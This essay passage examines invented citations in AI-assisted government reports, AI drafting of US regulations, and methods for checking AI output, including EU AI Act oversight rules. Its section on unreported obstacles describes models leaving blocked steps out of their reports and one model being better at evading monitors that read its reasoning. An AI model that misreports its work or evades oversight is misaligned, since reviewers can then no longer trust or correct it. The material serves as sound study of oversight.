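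The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, because the report contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, had spotted a book credited to a professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. In the corrected report, several real sources sometimes replaced a single invented one, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. The government said the recommendations had not changed. They could still be right, since Deloitte had also examined the system itself.

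Deloitte also charged the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. In November 2025 *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four references to research that did not seem to exist. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and it stood by its recommendations.

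Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes two further cases. A May 2025 White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and dozens of its footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations. Officials corrected the references and said the substance was the same. The report assessed the causes of childhood illness and left recommendations to a later strategy. At ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, outside researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report, or about 5%, were incorrect. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes. The agency corrected some of the links in a revised version, with no reported changes to its advice.

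None of these organisations announced that losing a source had changed a recommendation, although the South African AI policy is still unfinished. The recommendations may have had other support, such as interviews or data. The writers may also have reached their conclusions first and added research for appearance, or the organisation may prefer not to reopen a report it has already defended in public. A reader could tell these explanations apart only if the report showed which evidence each recommendation depended on.

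### Real sources that don't support the claim

Invented references are the easiest errors to catch in a policy paper. Each of the six in the South African paper included a journal, volume and page numbers, so a reader could check it against the contents page of that issue. At three minutes each, an official could have looked up all 39 references that weren't submissions in about two hours.

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much longer, because someone has to find the relevant passage and understand it, which may require knowledge of the field. At half an hour each, the same 39 references would take almost 20 hours.

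The White House report also misdescribed real studies, an error that checking whether the studies existed would not have caught. One researcher told the news site NOTUS that her study had involved college students, but the report used it as evidence about children. Another said that her team's review, which the report cited in a comparison of psychotherapy with medication, had not covered psychotherapy.

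The South African draft also cites some papers that are odd sources for its definitions, though they wouldn't appear on a list of fake references. It cites a paper about forecasting electricity use to define machine learning, and a paper on classifying heart scans to explain unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without labels. The draft's definitions are roughly right, and such papers may define these terms in passing, but they are strange choices for anyone looking for a good source.

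A selective summary can mislead readers even when every citation in it is accurate. Suppose that, of ten published studies of a safety rule, three found that it reduced injuries and seven found no effect. If a report cites only the three and describes each correctly, someone checking its citations will find no errors, but readers will think the evidence for the rule is stronger than it is. The checker would have to search the research independently to find the other seven studies.

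A wrong number can do more damage than an invented source. Suppose a proposed rule would cost £40 million and reduce injuries from 4 to 2 a year for every 100,000 workers. With a million workers, that means 20 fewer injuries a year, at £2 million per injury prevented. A drafter who confuses the 50% reduction with 50 fewer injuries per 100,000 workers will predict 500 fewer, at £80,000 each. The source exists and does report a 50% reduction, but the mistake could make a rule that costs too much look like good value.

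The South African draft says AI is projected to contribute about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. It gives no source there, and doesn't say whether the figure is for one year or a total over several. If it is a total over six years, the average is only $3.3 trillion a year. No recommendation obviously depends on the figure, but it helps make the case for acting quickly.

### Human citation errors

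In fairness to these reports, people made citation errors long before language models existed. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of the references misreported the source in some way, about half of those seriously. The South African list also cites a well-known textbook under two authors' first names instead of their surnames. A person may have made that mistake, and it does little harm because the entry includes a working link.

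Inventing an entire article seems much rarer without AI. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found that 2.6% of academic papers from 2025 contained at least one citation that AI may have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024. The defence is therefore weak for invented references but strong for misreported ones, because a human-written report whose sources all exist could easily misrepresent more of them than an AI-assisted report with a few invented sources.

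Even so, an invented reference is a good reason to examine the rest of the document, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. If nobody spent three minutes checking the reference, probably nobody did the checks that take half an hour.

Invented references are a warning sign that may soon become less common. Many language models can now search the web and cite pages that exist, and software can look up references automatically. The remaining errors will more often involve real sources. A source that seems to support a wrong claim could mislead an official checking a policy draft, as such sources often misled the dermatologists who used CORA.

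### Rules on disclosure and checking

Both South African departments have promised to make staff declare their use of AI. Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that her department had begun to develop a framework for responsible AI use, with rules on disclosure, checking and accountability. She said it was also working with the National School of Government on guidance for other institutions. Home Affairs is adding AI declarations and checks to its approval process. ASSAf (2026), the country's science academy, called for greater transparency and expert oversight.

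Reviewers can use a declaration of AI use to decide where to look more closely, but only if the person making it is honest. Officials who have just seen colleagues suspended may be less willing to admit that they used ChatGPT, even though both departments say that using AI is acceptable. Malatsi accepted that people will sometimes fail to disclose it, deliberately or not, and that the department needs checks that don't rely on disclosure. One such check is to look up every reference, which would also catch sources invented by people.

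Home Affairs has also hired a law firm to review every policy document produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The review could show how common the problem is, which a few scandals cannot. If the lawyers check only whether the sources exist, they should finish fairly quickly, even with more than three years of documents. Checking whether those sources support the policies would take far longer. The expert panel on the AI policy has to assess both the references and the supporting evidence, but its seven unpaid members have only one document to review.

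## Drafting regulations with AI

Unlike the South African policy papers, US federal regulations have the force of law. In January 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules help prevent plane crashes, gas pipeline explosions and derailments of freight trains carrying toxic cargo. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees.

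### The plan and the demonstration

According to notes of a January meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's chief lawyer, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted staff to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said. "We want good enough."

More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, and staff would do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. But one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

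That was an error of omission, and an unusually visible one. It is weak evidence about what AI can do, because it rests on one person's memory of a demonstration in which the AI was given a few keywords, and a fuller request would probably have produced the missing text. The presenter's view of the staff's role is more worrying. Three people said he showed little concern about false statements in the drafts, since staff would deal with those, and one employee understood that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". Yet South African officials had read their draft policy many times without noticing its invented references.

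One employee recalled that the presenter also described most of a rule's preamble as "word salad". The preamble is the explanation published with a rule. Parts of it are routine, but it also contains the agency's reasons for the rule, which a court will examine if someone sues.

The department now has fewer people to check drafts. In the year after President Trump returned to office, its workforce of 57,000 shrank by nearly 4,000, or about 7%, including more than 100 attorneys. ProPublica doesn't say how many of them wrote rules. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the regulations.

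### What has happened since

The department did not reply to ProPublica's questions. Zerzan had called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that it was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing. The plan may be smaller than it sounded. But an employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

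ProPublica did not name that rule, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been published. The department and its aviation agency have published other rules. Crowell's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) describes several from around the start of July, including one that carried out a court's decision to strike down a 2024 rule on airline fees.

In August the department issued a general policy on AI (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), though the posted copy still gives its effective date as the placeholder "July XX, 2026". If staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The policy does not specify how thorough this review must be. The department will delete prompts and outputs after seven days, but staff must first move any official records to a proper archive. Years later, a court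 may want to know what officials asked the AI to do, and whether it can find out will depend on whether someone saved the prompt.

Some lawsuits have sought information about AI in rulemaking. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four other agencies for records of how they use AI to remove regulations. That case was still open in May 2026, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen. Another group has sued the Department of Education over its apparent use of AI to review public comments. Skerry wrote that nobody yet knew whether a rule drafted by Gemini would survive a court challenge.

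### Who reviews a US rule

An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and then issue a final rule with a detailed justification (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House reviews the more important rules before publication. Afterwards, people affected by a rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule can fail that test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

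These reviewers look for different things, and so miss different errors:

| Reviewer | Can catch | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agency experts and lawyers | Wrong technical limits, conflicts with existing rules | Errors in passages they have no time to check |
| White House office | Implausible costs and benefits, conflicts between agencies | Technical errors that barely change the costs |
| Members of the public | Practical problems, false statements, missing evidence | Errors that benefit the companies most likely to comment |
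| Courts | Inadequate reasons, ignored objections, lack of legal authority | Errors that nobody sues over |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) adds extra steps for the department's most expensive rules, including an additional public notice for any rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year or lead to the loss of at least 75,000 jobs over five years. A less expensive rule would get only the ordinary review, even if it contained a dangerous mistake.

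### An invented example of a missing exception

Suppose an existing rule lets freight trains travel 1,000 miles between brake inspections, but only 500 miles when the temperature is below −10°C, because air brakes leak more in the cold. Officials ask a language model to rewrite the rule in plainer English without changing what it requires. The new version keeps the 1,000-mile limit but drops the cold-weather exception, with a preamble stating that the requirements are the same.

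If trains make 10,000 trips of between 500 and 1,000 miles in such weather each year, the rewrite removes at least 10,000 inspections. If inspectors would have found a serious fault on one train in 200, then 50 trains a year now continue with faulty brakes.

A proofreader would find nothing wrong, because every sentence is clear and the limit of 1,000 miles is correct. A brake specialist would probably remember the exception, if the department still employed one and gave her the draft. The White House office would see a rule presented as changing nothing, and therefore no costs to examine. Railway companies might well notice the mistake, but they would have little reason to object because it saves them money. A railway workers' union would have a reason to object, and a single comment from it could be enough to restore the exception. If nobody commented, the error might not reach a court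 until after an accident.

Software could reveal this omission in minutes by comparing the old and new wording line by line. But a completely new rule has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to know which exceptions it needs.

### What a court caught

A case from August 2026 shows how a court can catch errors in an agency's evidence. The US health department had set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, which required programmes to teach "body literacy", or how the body works when healthy. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the grant notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the groups that sued looked up each one. Two did not seem to exist, and three had not appeared in the journals named. The notices cited one article on adolescents' decisions, but the real article that the department may have meant was about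 infections in adults with several partners.

Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the changes while the case continues. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes his view that they were "likely arbitrary and capricious". Cooper described such citations as a hallmark of AI, but that is an inference, and some of his objections did not depend on the footnotes. He accepted that the department could choose its own approach to teenage pregnancy, as long as its conditions were reasonable, explained and consistent with Congress's intent.

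The court acted quickly, about two months after the department issued the notices, but it learned of the false citations because an opponent had the money and motive to check them. Even looking up every source would not reveal the missing exception in the railway rule, which cites no sources.

### Sorting public comments

Agencies already use AI at the comment stage, where it could do a lot of good because a proposed rule can attract hundreds of thousands of comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to classify each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and attitude.

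Agencies frequently hire outside firms to read and summarise public comments, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, so it is often fairer to compare AI with a contractor than with agency staff. AI could do this work much faster, and possibly no worse. The same post argues that agencies largely settle their rules before asking for comments, and that companies comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. If so, public comment was already a weaker check on agencies than the formal process suggests.

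But an agency needs to know what commenters argue more than how many support or oppose the rule, because it has to respond to every significant argument, however few people make it. Suppose 10,000 people comment on the invented railway rule and five of them mention the missing exception. The AI could correctly label all five as opponents and group them with 4,000 others. Officials who then checked a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 comments would have about a 90% chance of missing all five.

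*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests two better tests. An agency could run the AI on comments about an old rule and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. For a new rule, staff could pick out comments they independently consider significant and check whether the AI's summary includes the arguments in those comments. In the railway example, they might start with comments from the unions and brake manufacturers.

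AI also makes comments easier to produce. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have decided the vote, but having so many makes the few useful ones harder to find. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Transportation, has predicted that people will eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Commenting could become one of these interactions if one AI writes the objections and another summarises them.

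### The argument for "good enough"

There is a serious argument behind Zerzan's remark, reckless as it sounds. GovExec reported in 2025 that writing or revoking a rule typically takes a year. People can die while they wait for a safety rule. Suppose a carefully written rule would prevent 30 deaths a year, while a rougher version would prevent 24 but could take effect a year sooner. The rough rule would have prevented 24 deaths before the careful one took effect, and the careful one would need another four years to catch up. Officials could use that time to improve the rough rule.

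The department has accepted part of this argument in its own procedures. Some commenters wanted it to commission a study whenever it lacked the data to weigh a rule's costs and benefits. The department replied that urgent safety needs may require it to act at once.

But the rough rule also has to survive in court. If a judge strikes it down after a year and the department takes another year to replace it, the rough rule prevents 24 deaths in those two years, compared with 30 for the careful one. Even supporters of AI in rulemaking recognise this danger. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* describes enormous potential in using AI to search existing regulations for duplication and departures from the law, but says a court could reject a final rule full of errors, even minor ones that are easy to fix.

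The argument also assumes that a rougher rule is only slightly less effective. That may be true of a slightly cautious speed limit, but the railway rule without its exception is worse than the rule it replaced. Faster drafting also speeds up the removal of protections as much as their creation, because revoking a rule usually means writing another one. For each significant new regulation, the department must identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke. Revoking them faster benefits the public if they are useless, but does harm sooner if they are effective protections.

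It's also unclear how much time a 20-minute draft would save. The department proposed its new rulemaking procedures on 16 May 2025 and received 18 comments before the comment period closed a month later. It published the final rule, with only modest changes, on 27 April 2026, more than ten months after comments closed. The 18 comments can't have taken very long to read. Some of that time may have gone on writing, but internal approval and competing priorities could account for most of it, and Gemini wouldn't reduce those delays.

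Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in agency rulemaking. Skerry argues that checking an AI's evidence and looking for omissions would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. She gives no measurements, and her claim is too broad. *Some First Principles* points out that a lawyer can read one court decision and confirm that an AI has understood it, but would struggle to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant decision. The essay recommends that agencies avoid AI where checking the answer would take as much work as producing it.

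AI could still explain technical concepts, tidy up prose and argue against a proposal before the public sees it. An official might ask it to object to the railway rule as a brake inspector would, and its objections might include the missing exception. If they didn't, she would still need to ask a brake inspector.

*Some First Principles* also proposes that agencies produce only as much AI text as their staff have time to check. For example, if a team has 120 hours a month for review and needs 40 hours to check a rule properly, it can approve only three rules a month, even if Gemini drafts thirty.

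## How reviewers can find errors that look right

Reviewers can overlook errors even when they read and edit a document. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four drafts, and the doctors could edit every draft before "sending" it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four.

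Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word, according to epocrates. For a typical faulty draft, about six doctors corrected the error, about eight changed nothing, and about six edited the text but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as a sign that the doctor checked the content.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Some of that reduction may have come from doctors not checking the drafts.

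Four errors in a simulation are too few to establish how doctors behave at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in hospital pilots, doctors rarely used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply, but editing for tone or length doesn't remove an error.

Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a doctor checking a note of her own consultation already knows what the patient said. Speech software's errors also tend to look odd, such as a wrong word in the middle of a sentence, while a language model's errors usually read smoothly.

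### Estimating the errors that remain

A hospital or engineering firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting a known number in the work they check. It can then use that share to estimate how many real errors they have missed.

Suppose a manager adds 20 errors to a batch of documents. The reviewers find 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%, along with 30 real errors. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the total:

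**real errors = 30 / (12/20) = 50**

If reviewers find 30 real errors and 12 of 20 errors planted to test them, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 50 real errors and 20 remain. But if the planted errors were easier to find, and the reviewers caught only 40% of the real ones, there were 75 real errors and 45 remain. Even if both kinds are equally easy to find, finding 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would leave between 7 and 53 real errors. A useful test needs more than 20 planted errors, including omissions and dangerous mistakes as well as false statements and slips.

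Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. In the patient-message experiment, four of the 18 drafts contained errors, so the catch rate could be lower in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The manager also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the documents.

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors remain without planting any. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, the second reviewer found 60% of the first one's errors. Her 24 are then probably about 60% of all the errors, which gives a total of 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If they find the same 30 and miss the same 20, the estimated total is 30, with none remaining.

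### Answering first

A doctor who writes down her own answer before reading the AI's can see where the two differ. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI systems that review computer code, cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

Deciding first offers limited protection. It made almost no difference in the experiment with six radiologists, and CORA still misled dermatologists who had already answered. But a doctor who writes down her answer first can see where to spend her time, because if it conflicts with the AI's, at least one of the two must be wrong or incomplete. She learns less when they agree, since she and the AI may have made the same mistake.

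Working out an answer independently and then comparing it with the AI's takes about as long as doing the work without AI. If a doctor needs ten minutes to reach an answer and two to compare it with the AI's, the case takes twelve minutes, so the AI may improve her decision but doesn't save her any time. She could instead write down only the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous alternative, which might take a minute but would leave her less to compare with the AI's plan.

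### Reaching the result by another route

Reviewers often miss errors when they reread a calculation, because each step follows from the one before. They can instead work out the result a different way and compare the two answers, as an engineer does when she checks a computer model of a beam by hand.

Imagine a medicine with a daily limit of 60 mg for each kilogram of body weight. An AI drafts instructions for a child who weighs 20 kg: 12 ml, four times a day. It has calculated correctly for a syrup containing 25 mg per millilitre, but the pharmacy has supplied one containing 50. A pharmacist who works backwards from the bottle gets:

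**12 ml × 4 × 50 mg/ml = 2,400 mg a day, or 120 mg per kilogram**

This is twice the limit. If she had followed the AI's own steps, she would have confirmed the dose for the wrong syrup.

Some policy errors are even easier to find this way. In the earlier safety rule example, a drafter predicted 500 fewer injuries a year. Anyone who multiplied the current injury rate by the number of workers would have seen that there were only 40 to prevent.

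The second check has to use different inputs from the first where possible. If a child's record says 20 kg but she weighs 12 kg, a pharmacist who works backwards from the bottle to check the dose will miss the error unless someone weighs her, because the pharmacist and the AI are both using the wrong weight.

### Finding what is missing

Omissions are easier to catch with a list of what must be included. For the treatment plan of a patient who has had a severe reaction to a drug, the list might include stopping the drug, informing the doctor who prescribed it and referring the patient to an allergy specialist. The reviewer can then check the plan for each item.

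Someone should write the list before reading the AI's answer, or the list will tend to contain whatever the answer included. This takes time, but one list can serve many cases. If a specialist spends eight hours on a list that colleagues use for 1,000 patients, her work comes to about half a minute per patient.

A list can also make a reviewer stop too early. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao gave a language model 30 pairs of code samples, each made up of code with a security flaw and the same code after a programmer had fixed it. The model judged both samples correctly in 10 pairs without help, but in only five or six when it was given a checklist of points to confirm, because it called more of the code safe after working through the list. The experiment was small and involved an AI reviewer, but a doctor who has ticked twelve boxes may also feel that she has finished, even if the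 plan lacks something that the specialist didn't think to list.

### Tracing sources and reading explanations

Reviewers rarely have time to trace every claim to its source. If one of a report's 40 claims is false, a random check of ten has a 25% chance of including the false one. Reviewers do better when they start with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

Reviewers should also look closely at reassuring claims, such as "this drug does not interact with the patient's other medicines" or "the requirements are unchanged", because a reassurance, unlike a warning, gives them a reason to stop investigating. The AI misled the British screening readers most badly when it had marked nothing on the image.

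An AI's explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. According to research that Liu and Gao cite, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If an AI recommends halving a dose because the patient's kidney function was 28 on 3 March, the doctor can check this against one laboratory result. If it recommends a treatment because the patient's symptoms fit an autoimmune disease better than an infection, the explanation may sound just as good, but the doctor has to make most of the diagnosis to check it.

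Reviewers can therefore ask for explanations that cite a measurement, a page or a clause in a building code. Even then, the doctor in the first example needs to know whether a kidney result of 28 is a reason to halve the dose of that drug.

### What would have to be true

An answer can also depend on conditions that the AI never states. For example, if injuries fell by 20% at a city's junctions with new speed cameras, a language model might recommend cameras at every junction. That recommendation is sound only if the cameras caused the fall and drivers didn't move to other streets and have their accidents there. If injuries also fell by 15% at similar junctions without cameras, most of the improvement probably had another cause.

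Language models can often identify such conditions, but may not mention them unless asked. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of organisations in which AI use was correlated with some outcome. The evidence was never good enough to show that one had caused the other. The models acknowledged this in 91.7% to 100% of their answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. Of 200 answers to requests for a specific recommendation or a rationale, only one acknowledged it.

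Okumura then used a single sentence to ask the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", which restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. An official who asks for a recommendation may therefore have to make a second request to learn how weak the evidence is.

However, caution was the right response in all of Okumura's scenarios, so a model that became more doubtful whenever it was questioned would have scored perfectly. Asking a model to think again can also make a correct answer wrong. In one of Liu and Gao's preliminary tests, a model changed seven of its judgements when it revisited them, and five of those changes turned a correct "safe" into a false alarm. The reviewer should use the model's second answer as a list of things to look up, such as the injury figures for junctions without cameras, and base her decision on what she finds.

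### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can read every line of a 500-page document in minutes, so it is useful for finding totals that don't add up or limits that differ between chapters. The substance of treatment plans also often improved when one model revised another's work. However, language models that judged building designs without any calculations were wrong about more than half of the designs they accepted.

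Liu and Gao's main experiment tested how false information about the work affects an AI reviewer. The models had to decide whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, and they usually also had notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that an existing check was missing. The study covered 16,572 judgements from 11 versions and settings of models made by four companies.

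False assurances about code lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models could have tested the assurances just as easily, since they had the code. A reviewer of a bridge design faces similar assurances, such as a certificate that someone has checked every joint.

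Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, worked well on the first set of code but failed on new code. A better method was to check each assurance against the code in a separate request and then show the reviewer which ones were false. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance. The experiment used short, isolated pieces of code, so the figures may not carry over to treatment plans or regulations.

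Models from all four companies showed the same weakness, so a hospital can't count on avoiding it by buying its second AI from a different supplier. Models can also share errors because they learned from the same texts. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and the reviewing AI usually misses 20% of errors. We would expect 20 to get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from outdated medical guidance that both models learned, the reviewer may miss all 40, plus 12 of the other 60, and 52 get through.

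Comparing the answers of several models can miss an error in the input they share. If a patient's record omits her penicillin allergy, every model given that record may list penicillin as safe for her. A nurse who asks the patient about allergies is a better check than another model.

Withholding the author's assurances from the reviewer also helps. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which removing the comments from code protected AI reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments. In another, researchers refined misleading descriptions of code changes until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real flaws. A third study, with 100 samples, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger probably varies a lot with the model and the wording.

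### Obstacles that the AI does not report

Some errors can't be seen in the finished document. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests for unwanted behaviour. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

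An engineer might ask an AI agent to summarise the ground conditions on a site from six borehole reports. One file won't open, so the agent summarises the other five without mentioning the missing report. The engineer checks every statement against its source and finds no errors. But the sixth borehole went through soft clay under one corner of the building, and the soil strength that the summary gives for the whole site doesn't account for it.

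A reviewer could find this error in a minute by checking the record of the agent's work, which would show six attempts to open a file and only five successes. The record should come from the software that runs the agent, because the agent may leave out the missing file again if the engineer asks it to describe what it did.

Reviewers can also read the reasoning that many agents write out before they act, though it is less dependable than a list of actions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they see both the reasoning and the actions. Failures such as a file that won't open are much easier to find, and ordinary software can search a long record for every step that failed.

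### Dividing the work between experts and outsiders

Much of this checking doesn't require an expert. A careful outsider, meaning someone who reads closely but doesn't know the field, can do part of almost every method:

| Method | A careful outsider can | An expert has to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Do very little | Write the answer |
| Another route | Test totals, units and figures that conflict | Choose a second method and explain any difference |
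| List of what must be there | Look for each item | Write the list and notice unusual cases |
| Tracing sources | Confirm that the source exists and contains the stated figure | Judge whether it supports the claim |
| What would have to be true | Ask the question and look up recorded facts | Recognise conditions that nobody has stated |
| Record of the work | Find missing files and failed steps | Judge whether they change the result |

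An outsider with a good checklist could have noticed that a plan for the woman with melanoma lacked a referral to an allergy specialist. Without the checklist, he would have had no reason to expect that referral. He also couldn't have judged whether another dose of the drug was too dangerous for her.

Organisations can save experts' time by having someone else first do the checks that don't require expertise. If an assistant finds that three of a report's sources don't exist, the expert can send it back without reading it. But if the report passes, the expert may take the assistant's check as a sign that the content is sound.

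For short pieces of work, even a divided check may take more time than it saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves.

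A doctor might reasonably use AI-drafted replies for appointments and paperwork, and write her own about new symptoms or changes of medicine. She would still have to read each patient's message in full before choosing, because a request to move an appointment may mention chest pain in its last line.

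## Legal and institutional duties to check AI

Some laws already require people to check important work, such as structural designs and US regulations. The newer rules on AI mostly require that a person can review its output, with much less focus on whether that person will catch its errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

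They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, since Skitka's students knew that their cockpit aid could fail and the doctors in Lahore had 20 hours of training in AI, yet both groups followed wrong advice. The provider can print a warning, but it has little control over some causes of the bias, such as how many images a hospital has a radiologist read in an hour. The article also requires effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the oversight works.

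Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second checker only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, which includes most medical devices that use AI, or because of its purpose. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and European Commission's *Essential Services* give examples of the second kind:

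| Field | High-risk | Outside the class or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Spotting heavy loads on weak bridges, adjusting traffic lights, monitoring water pressure | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Public benefits | Recommending who gets unemployment benefit, flagging claims for investigation | Summarising medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits |
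| Emergencies | Ranking emergency calls by urgency, prioritising patients in an emergency department | Transcribing emergency calls |

The exemptions depend heavily on people checking properly. The Commission exempts the medical summaries because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if a summary leaves out a diagnosis, the official can find this out only by reading the reports, the work the summary was supposed to save.

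The Commission also excludes software that warns of power cuts, partly because a false warning doesn't cause a power cut. But a failure to warn might reassure the operators. Similarly, British screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing.

The infrastructure category covers managing and operating infrastructure, so a language model that designs a bridge seems to fall outside it. The public benefits category covers decisions about individual people, so it doesn't seem to include drafting a policy or regulation either.

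Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, including most medical devices, Sánchez gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

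Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the oversight required. He argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame for the harm these algorithms cause from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

Suppose a city gives an official seven hours to review 200 AI recommendations on benefit claims, or about two minutes for each. If she approves a wrong refusal, the city can say that a human made the decision, although the city bought the system and set her workload. South African members of Parliament had a similar worry about the two officials suspended over the AI policy.

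Evidence from medicine shows that people can oversee some AI systems fairly well under some conditions. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial overruled more than half of the AI's most urgent flags, and dermatologists usually kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong. Green's claim that people can't oversee AI is therefore too sweeping. But Green mainly objects to organisations assuming that their own staff will do it well, and they can't assume that.

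Green largely accepts that oversight can be tested. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Joint Activity Testing, or a trial with planted errors, could provide the evidence. The test would have to match the real workload, because an official who catches errors when reviewing 20 cases a day may miss them when reviewing 200.

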